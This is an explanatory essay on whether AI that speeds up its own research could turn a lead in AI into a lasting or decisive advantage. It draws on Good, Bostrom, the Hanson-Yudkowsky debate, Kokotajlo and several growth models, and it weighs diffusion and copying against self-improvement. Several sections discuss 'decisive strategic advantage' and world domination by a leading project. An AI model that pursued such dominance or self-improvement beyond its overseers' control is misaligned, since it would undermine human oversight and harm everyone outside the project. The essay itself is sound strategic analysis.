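# Would self-improving AI make a technological lead last longer than past leads did?

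## What is the argument that an AI lead would be different?

A country or company has a technological lead when it can make or do something that its rivals cannot yet match. Britain once had such a lead in textile machinery, and the United States had one in atomic weapons. These leads have tended to shrink because rivals copied, spied, hired skilled people away and invested their own money. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think that a lead in AI might grow instead.

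The argument is that AI, unlike a bomb or a ship, can help design its successor. Engineers design new bombs and ships, and the other side has engineers too. But AI research is intellectual work, and AI systems have become good at intellectual work. A system that can do AI research can help build a better system, which can help build one better still, in a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Whoever has the most capable AI (the leader) then also has the best means of making the next generation, while those behind (the followers) work with something weaker. A lead of a few months could widen until no follower can close it.

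### How a company develops an AI model

The work that a self-improving AI would take over from researchers includes training new models. A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust little by little until the model performs well. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes two stages of this training. The model first learns from large quantities of internet text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it works on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers.

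Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and his co-founders were among the first to document that results improve smoothly as developers scale up training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Much of that money pays for compute, the hardware companies use to train and run AI and to test ideas.

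Developers can also get more out of the hardware they have. Amodei calls such an improvement a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. He writes that the leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. In early 2025 he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling roughly fourfold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software, so a company that doubles both its chips and its efficiency has four times as much.

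Efficiency gains come from experiments. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. If the change helps, it goes into the next big training run. These experiments also take chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said training its V3 model cost about $6 million. But press reports said it had 50,000 advanced chips, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a single training run and the second covers hardware that lasts for years. Still, Amodei explains that companies own far more chips than their best-known models need, and use the rest to develop the ideas behind those models or to train larger ones that aren't ready.

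Automated AI research means AI systems doing the human part of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides that part into execution, review and decisions. Execution includes writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Review means checking the work. Decisions cover which questions to pursue, which experiments to run and which expensive training runs to approve.

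Companies have automated execution more than any other part of AI development. In November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though people were still involved in every part of the work it measured. Humans still set the broad direction and approve the costly steps.

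Automation does not replace the hardware. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown that if all the most brilliant people in the world worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its compute, there would probably be less progress than there is today.

### Lag and capability gap

People can mean two different things when they say a lead is growing, and the two are often confused.

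A lag is the number of months a follower takes to reach a capability after the leader has reached it. For example, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. A capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capabilities at one moment, such as when the leader's model solves 60% of a set of tasks and the follower's solves 40%.

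A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path six months later. The leader's advantage is then whatever it gained in the past six months. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so the leader always has twice as much as the follower. If automated research raises growth to sixteenfold a year, the same lag gives the leader four times as much. In general, if effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the lag is L years, the ratio is g raised to the power L. At hundredfold growth, a lag of only three months gives a ratio of about 3.2, which is larger than the ratio of two from a six-month lag at fourfold growth. So a follower could shorten its lag and still fall further behind in what its AI can do.

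Diffusion is the spread of know-how from leader to followers by any route, including publication, hiring, imitation and theft, and it shortens the lag between them. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The following January DeepSeek released R1, which in Amodei's view essentially replicated that preview. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models, a technique known as distillation. Even without distillation, OpenAI had shown everyone that the approach worked.

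### From Good to Anthropic

The statistician Irving John Good (1959) described this loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1965) gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In this argument, Good compared machines with people and did not discuss a race between two owners of machines.

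In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it could dictate the future. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* credits him with the term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage". It means that a project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than having the best product or even the best army.

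Bostrom argues that whether one project gains a decisive lead depends largely on how the usual lag between competitors compares with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He looked at six Cold War technologies and put the lag between the first superpower and the second at about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives the typical lag as a few months to a few years. The leader would almost certainly finish a takeoff of days or weeks before anyone else had started, while several projects would go through a takeoff of decades side by side.

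In the intermediate case, suppose that the takeoff lasts a year and the leader enters it six months ahead. It takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is in its sixth month and still three months short of the crossover. The lag is still six months, but the gap in capability has widened because the leader has spent the last three months improving rapidly while the follower is still improving slowly.

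In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement equals the effort applied to the system divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. He expects a period of rapid improvement because, after the crossover, the effort grows with the AI's own ability. In one of his illustrations, an AI that had been doubling in capacity every 18 months doubles again in 7.5 months. That result depends on resistance continuing to fall as the AI improves, and Bostrom acknowledged that nobody yet knew how resistance behaves in the relevant range.

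Amodei applied the argument to policy in a 2025 essay on whether the United States should restrict the sale of AI chips to China. If China cannot get millions of chips, he wrote, then only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least temporarily. He said it was unclear whether that would last, but there was "at least the possibility" that, because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His claim assumes that the follower is already short of chips.

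Quotations often omit the hedges. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites only the final words, beneath the much stronger statement that once AI does most AI research, any gap "could only grow over time". The paper is describing, not defending, a school of thought it calls the dominance doctrine. Some members of that school did make claims that strong. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck, reported on by TechCrunch, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, thought it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

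Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss the same possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, they describe "intelligence recursion" as a path to "strategic monopoly", and suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Yet they do not recommend a government-led bid for monopoly, which they regard as destabilising.

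Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements. As AI models do more of the research, this feedback loop speeds up, until the compute advantage becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic puts the American lead over China at several months or more, and thinks the right policies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Those figures are modest for a self-reinforcing lead, and the company also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. It has a commercial interest in the policies it proposes, since they would hold back competitors. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response in the ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's confidence to religious dogma.

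### The case that AI will spread like other technologies

People can consider AI important and still doubt that a lead in it would last. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that permanently changed the balance of power, and that every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where the runner-up has a slightly worse version. He made an exception for an AI that improves itself explosively past some threshold, but doubted that this would happen while compute was often the limiting resource.

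The stealth bomber example is less reassuring the faster AI progresses. Alexander assumed that being two years behind would mean having slightly worse AI. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year gap is already a sixteenfold difference, and faster progress would make it much larger.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the economic reasoning in a guest section of Grace's post. A small group with a technological advantage will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so the others overtake it. Usually the group sells or leases its technology before then, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Anyone who expects AI to give a decisive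 strategic advantage therefore has to explain why AI differs from most technologies.

That number is out of date. Amodei expected the strongest systems to cost tens of billions of dollars, and by the same reasoning a developer that spends $50 billion would need a 200-fold jump. That is still a large jump, and the leader is still competing with everyone else's research combined, not just the runner-up's. In the discussion under the post, Christiano also agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So he and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how likely a very fast change is, and much less about its consequences.

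Another objection, a political one, is that growth will be continuous, many projects will share in it through trade and theft, and coalitions will form to balance whoever is in front. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described this view in order to argue against it in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The Industrial Revolution went roughly like that. It concentrated power in a few nations, but there were always at least a few, and they kept each other in check. Logic alone can't settle whether a lead will last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) reports simulations in which early leads fade under some conditions and compound under others.

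### What would have to be true

Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of talk about an AI race, who identifies three assumptions behind the strong version of the argument. Two are that AI can speed up AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He finds it plausible that such a point exists. The argument needs several more steps to get from faster research to a lasting lead.

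The argument first requires a strong feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. If improvements in the AI systems doing the research only partly make up for that, automation gives the leader a temporary speedup, and followers get a similar one when they automate.

The argument also assumes that compute won't cap the self-improvement loop. A company with a million new AI researchers and the same chips as before may have most of them waiting to run their experiments. This assumption is in some tension with Anthropic's version of the argument, in which a shortage of chips holds the Chinese companies back, because compute then has to matter enough to slow the followers but not so much that it stops the leader.

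The argument also requires that followers be unable to copy what the leader finds. Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind American ones partly because of large-scale distillation of the American models, along with talent and loopholes in the export controls. If copying keeps working this well, each advance by the leader will also help the followers, and the lag will stay short however fast the leader moves.

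The gap also has to last long enough to matter, which depends on what the leader wants to do with it. A few months may be enough to win customers but may not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage for that time and somewhat longer, but it did not turn that advantage into lasting control.

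## Did earlier technologies never improve themselves?

Many earlier technologies helped improve themselves. A good lathe can cut the screws for a more accurate lathe, and engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on the old ones. AI looks unprecedented when compared with ships and atomic bombs, which do little to produce their successors. Other technologies have helped improve themselves for centuries, and the countries that led in them still lost their leads.

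Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Almost every technology meets the loose definition, but none has yet met the strictest.

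### British machines and American chips

British industry in the late eighteenth century had many feedback loops. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fired more steam engines. In the 1770s John Wilkinson's boring machine made cylinders accurate enough for James Watt's new engine, and one of the first of Watt's engines blew air into Wilkinson's iron furnaces. Parliament banned the export of machinery to keep these advantages at home, but the ban failed. As Kokotajlo recounts in his 2019 post for AI Impacts, spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints past customs officials, and craftsmen emigrated with what they knew. Britain's lead in making machines lasted roughly eighty years from the 1770s. By the 1850s the British government was buying American machine tools to make rifles for its army.

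The American lead in semiconductors began with the transistor in 1947 and lasted about forty years. Chips helped improve later chips, because faster chips made faster computers, which engineers used to lay out chips too complicated to draw by hand. But anyone could buy the computers. Japanese companies licensed American inventions, got better at manufacturing, invested heavily, and by the mid-1980s were selling more chips than the Americans. RAND attributes the end of both leads to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. That explanation is a little too simple for chips, since American companies regained the largest share of sales in the 1990s and still design most of the leading AI chips, although the most advanced factories are in Taiwan.

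The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 had no self-improvement loop, because a bomb is no help in designing the next one. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped end the monopoly.

A technology can help improve itself without its growth continually accelerating, because of diminishing returns. Economists measure the strength of this feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the technology gets 1% better and the number of researchers stays the same. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, growth with a fixed number of researchers keeps accelerating if the elasticity is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1.

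Suppose the exponent is 0.5. Once the technology is four times better, it gains twice as much each year as it did at the start. That gain is added to a level four times as high, so the percentage growth rate has halved. The industry can keep up its old percentage growth rate only by hiring more and more people.

This also helps followers, even when they copy nothing. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal staff, a leader that started ten years before its rival reaches four times the rival's level after twenty years of work. After a hundred years, the leader is at only about 1.2 times the rival's level, although the rival is still ten years behind.

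### The toolmaker that keeps its tools to itself

British machine-makers and American chip companies sold their products, sometimes to people who used them to compete. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if a company kept a strong self-improvement loop private. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

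Hanson observed that tools often help improve other tools, and that this can happen in a circle. Sometimes conditions allow a set of tools to improve one another especially fast, but these bursts usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have had effects large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then imagined a firm called UberTool, which has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions using them to improve one another in a rapid burst. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It reveals itself only when its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering this plan, and to ask what would convince them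 that it had even a tiny chance of working.

He chose Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a real example. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help its makers build better ones, then led a skilled team that spent years working on it. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few if any groups seem to have had a better view of where the technology was going.

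The team came nowhere near taking over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group dispersed. Hanson points out in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that the team would have done much better if it could have seen modern software, because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If UberTool sounds implausible for this reason, he asked, why should anyone believe that a small team of AI minds could improve itself until it took over the world?

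Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed, and blamed the weakness of the self-improvement loop. The mouse made some office work easier, but it could not design a better mouse. He suspected that Engelbart had overestimated how much thinking a computer could take on. Suppose someone believes that fighting with the typewriter takes ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really does. If they expect a 20% gain from a word processor, the real gain is 2%, because finding a good argument is as hard as before. The gain that matters for the loop is smaller still, since it includes only the extra skill at making better tools.

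Yudkowsky gave a similar account of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Some compilers also make the programs faster, and a programmer can run such a compiler on itself. In his simplified example, the compiler becomes 20% faster and uses the time saved to find more improvements, which bring the total to 24%, then 24.8%, and never beyond 25%. The compiler does improve itself, but each gain is a fifth of the one before, so further gains soon make little difference.

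Yudkowsky also explained why a firm in Engelbart's position can't grow faster than the economy by keeping secrets. Most of the technology it uses comes from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent. UberTool could avoid this limit only if it were itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the thinking done outside the firm. He imagined a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click.

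Hanson was unconvinced that this made AI a special case. He replied that many important innovations have let people deliberately change something they couldn't before, and asked why only changes to a mind's own design should count as recursive. Yudkowsky also wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs, to Hanson's list of factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Hanson wasn't sure what this meant, and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He gave more weight to whether information leaks to rivals. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while the early farmers and industrialists gained much less over their rivals, and he thought this was mainly because information had become easier to copy.

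Yudkowsky himself gave the best evidence against a simple version of his view. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules it used for rewriting. It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller well enough to become champion without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. So to keep improving, a system that can rewrite itself must also be good at choosing what to rewrite, and in 2008 no AI system was.

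### How much of the work the product takes over

That has changed now that AI companies leave most of their coding to AI systems. The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. It accepts that feedback loops are old, giving the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools. AI may differ in how much of the work of producing its next generation it takes over. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process.

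Asking how much a technology contributes to its own improvement is more useful than asking whether it improves itself, because the contribution can be partial. Watt's engine helped make iron for the next engine but contributed nothing to its design. Chip-design software does a large part of the design, though engineers still decide what to build. An AI that could do everything a human researcher does would do all the thinking needed to improve AI, though not necessarily the physical work.

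Simple arithmetic shows why the difference is so large. Suppose a machine does a share s of the research work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before. That is twice as fast if the machine does half the work, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. If Anthropic's figure of 26% for the research that Claude "leads" were a share of researchers' time, and Claude's part now took no time, the company would do research about 1.35 times as fast as without it. The measure doesn't map exactly onto time, so this figure gives only the rough size of the speedup.

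Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. A technology can do much of its own development and barely change the growth rate, because the tasks people still have to do limit the pace. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI agents that can handle much of the research process but lack "taste", meaning judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. A company with such agents can run far more of them, but each additional agent helps less unless the company also finds more people with taste.

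The arithmetic is harsher than necessary because it assumes that the human share of the work always takes as long as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a company's researchers, models and procedures as one system, and notes that the loop can be largely closed while many people still take part, provided they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. Someone who spends an hour choosing among a hundred finished experiments delays research much less than someone who has to write the code for each. The important factors are how much of a gain comes back as research productivity and how long that takes.

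That delay is another difference between AI and the older loops. A better chip can't be used until a factory can make it, which can take years, while a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that with full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The range is wide because, according to their source, the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between about eight months and about two years. Part of the fall comes from better hardware, so a hundredfold gain from software alone would take longer.

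Published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, leave open whether the loop would then beat diminishing returns. The history of lathes and chips can't settle this either, because people did nearly all the creative work in those loops.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

AI progress could instead be gradual, with many projects improving side by side. Christiano had described a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted this and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

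Kokotajlo began with warfare, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete too. No country ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, but one with that lead could have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and Kokotajlo considered leads of that length fairly common in technology.

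He used a simple model to explain how a project could keep such a lead. Each project discovers innovations and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use everything public plus its own private stock, so the leader doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world. If having more innovations also helps a project find new ones faster, the leader's stock grows faster than anyone else's. He thought leaks and spying would speed up much less than AI research, since they depend on people and institutions that would work much as they do now.

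In the scenario at the end of the post, the leading project starts a year ahead, but spying, selling and leaks cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But at the speeds he had assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so by his thirty-year standard the lead would be long enough only if progress were near the fast end of the range.

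Readers also disputed the history. One argued that the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, would have run out of fuel before it could conquer Europe, because the 1910 economy couldn't have supplied what its army needed. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons and still failed politically. Kokotajlo, who had said in the post that he wasn't a historian, disagreed about Germany. He accepted the point about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

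Christiano raised economic objections in the comments. Companies let others use their inventions because they get paid, and they spend the money on inventing more. A project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up this income and falls behind rivals that trade. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over just by selling products. If computing power decides the race, a project with more of it than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, which Christiano said would make it more like a coalition of states than a project.

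Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies can fund a project at a loss for years. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. But he later realized that in an economy growing as fast as he had assumed, whoever can afford to fund the leader one year may be comparatively poor the next. He thought a government could get around this by taxing the whole economy, and on this point the two men disagreed less than they had expected. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic now make their money in much this way, so companies have less need to choose between income and secrecy than Christiano's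 objection implies.

None of the comments caught what Kokotajlo came to regard as his real error, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had conflated a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. His model showed the gap growing between the leader's stock of private ideas and everyone else's. He took this to mean that the leader's lead in months would hold steady or grow, which doesn't follow.

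Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower picks up 100 new ideas a year. The leader is one year ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the follower picks up 1,000 ideas a year. The same 100 ideas then put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and the leader needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. This represents the case where every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars and provides most of the acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the time between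 them falls sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

He called his original argument wrong and said in the discussion that the corrected one led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Under the corrected argument, the more widely progress is spread across projects, the more its acceleration reduces the leader's time advantage. He still held that faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination, and that leads of that length are common. He also thought the balance would change if research became concentrated. He thought a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

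One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. "Maybe," Kokotajlo replied, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. If it does depend on ideas, a shorter lead in time need not weaken the leader, because its power depends on the capability gap.

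## Under what conditions does a lead widen?

If a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the capability gap is the progress the leader made in those months. The gap grows when progress speeds up, stays the same when progress is steady, and shrinks when progress slows down. So the effect of automated AI research on a lead depends on whether it accelerates progress and whether the follower stays the same number of months behind.

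### When AI improves its own software

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a company that has just handed all its AI research over to AI and has a fixed stock of chips. Software means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the programs built around a finished model. The level of software, S, doubles when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same hardware. If an improvement makes the AI smarter, Davidson and Houlden count it as the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful.

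In simplified form, software grows like this:

growth rate of S = k × S^(−b) × L^a

L is research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, and is normally below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the chips for experiments.

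Before automation, L depends on how many people the company can hire. Afterwards the researchers are copies of the company's own AI, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(b(r − 1)), where r = a/b

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, L. Doubling L multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, and software then has to double a/b times before the growing difficulty of research cancels that increase, so r = a/b.

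Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain why 1 is the dividing line. Each doubling takes about twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the company also has twice as much AI labour to do that work, so the next doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, labour grows faster than the work does, so each doubling is quicker than the last. Their historical example is the human population, where more people grew more food and also came up with better ways to farm. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed, as they expect it eventually will in any such process.

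This threshold is equivalent to the elasticity of 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' work, since the elasticity in this model is 1 + b(r − 1). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses it as a "reproduction number" of 1, like the one used for epidemics. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. The paper adds that progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates. Observers therefore can't tell from the speed of a leader's progress alone whether its lead will keep widening.

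Suppose the leader's software first doubles six months after automation, and the follower takes the same path, always six months behind. When the leader completes that doubling, it has twice the follower's software. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes six months and the ratio stays at two. If r is high enough for each doubling to take 20% less time than the last, the ratio reaches 5.8 by the leader's sixth doubling. If r is below 1 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the ratio falls to 1.3 by the sixth doubling.

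How fast the gap widens depends on a and b separately, since each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden's central guesses are 0.3 for a and 1.2 for r, which makes b 0.25. Each doubling then takes only about 3% less time than the last, and in the six-month example the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.3 by the sixth doubling. When r is only slightly above 1, a lead widens slowly unless the doublings come very fast.

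### What a four-month lag is worth

Automation may well make advances in AI come fast. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months and the follower is four months behind. The leader's software is then 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as efficient as the follower's. Suppose automated research then makes progress ten times faster, and the follower gets the same speedup four months after the leader. During those four months, the leader makes 40 months of progress at the old rate. Its software becomes 2^(40/6), or about 100, times as efficient as the follower's, and the ratio stays there once both are improving at the same rate.

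In this example r is 1, so the whole increase comes from the one-off jump in speed. If r were above 1, the gap would keep widening after the jump, and if r were below 1, it would start to shrink.

The hundredfold figure depends heavily on how fast software progress is before automation and how much automation speeds it up. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation would make progress 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. If progress only doubles in speed, the same four-month lag produces a 2.5-fold gap. For the starting speed, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of making a model. With a tenfold speedup, those two rates produce gaps of about 4-fold and about 2,000-fold.

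One way to convert a gap in software efficiency into a gap in capability is to use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The conversion is needed because a hundredfold gap in efficiency does not make the leader's AI a hundred times better at its work. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. If software gains count the same as extra compute, a 1.6-fold gap is worth about 3 points and a hundredfold gap about 30. At the accelerated pace, a follower four months behind would therefore trail by about 30 points, which is more than the 16 points between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

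The lead might also cover fewer abilities than the index suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broader abilities that make it useful elsewhere. Progress could accelerate in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while practical abilities that depend on scarce data improve at the old pace. The leader would then pull far ahead in AI research, and less far ahead in the economy. But Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out spillovers between the two kinds of ability, and they warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

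The worked example also assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader and that both are far from any ceiling. Its most doubtful assumption is that the lag stays at four months. That holds for a follower that copies nothing, like the second car in Kokotajlo's comparison, but one that copies the leader can shorten the lag. If the lag also fell tenfold, to about 12 days, the gap would stay at 1.6 times.

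*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds copying to a model of this kind. The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. In the paper's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks. Copying also counteracts a widening gap, since a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario and did not measure them.

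When followers can copy the leader, an r above 1 is no longer enough to widen the gap. Software that doubles every six months would double 20 times a year after a tenfold speedup. With Davidson and Houlden's central values for a and b, a leader one doubling ahead improves about 3.5% faster than its follower, which adds about 0.7 of a doubling to its lead over a year. Diffusion at Gan's rate would take away about 1.3 doublings a year. Even if the leader's software started out doubling every three months, Davidson and Houlden's faster assumption, and then sped up eightfold, the lead would grow by only about 1.1 doublings a year before diffusion. The comparison is rough because Gan measures the gap on a different scale, but it means that a self-improvement loop strong enough to accelerate progress for everyone could still be too weak to widen a lead.

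### How money and customers can widen a lead

A leader in AI can use it to improve more than software. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that designs better chips and AI-controlled robots that build more of them. In their model, progress accelerates if the r values of the separate feedback loops add up to more than 1. But chip companies can sell to followers too, so better chips widen a lead only if the leader gets them sooner or in greater numbers.

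Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. They note that this already happens inside individual AI companies, although investors still fund most of the spending. Here too, several loops can be strong enough together even if each is too weak alone.

In the RAND study whose simulations came up earlier, Tobias Sytsma applied this reasoning to rival economies. He asked when an early lead becomes what he calls a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the lead has reinforced itself until, barring a large outside shock, the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. This is a weaker concept than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it covers only economic resources.

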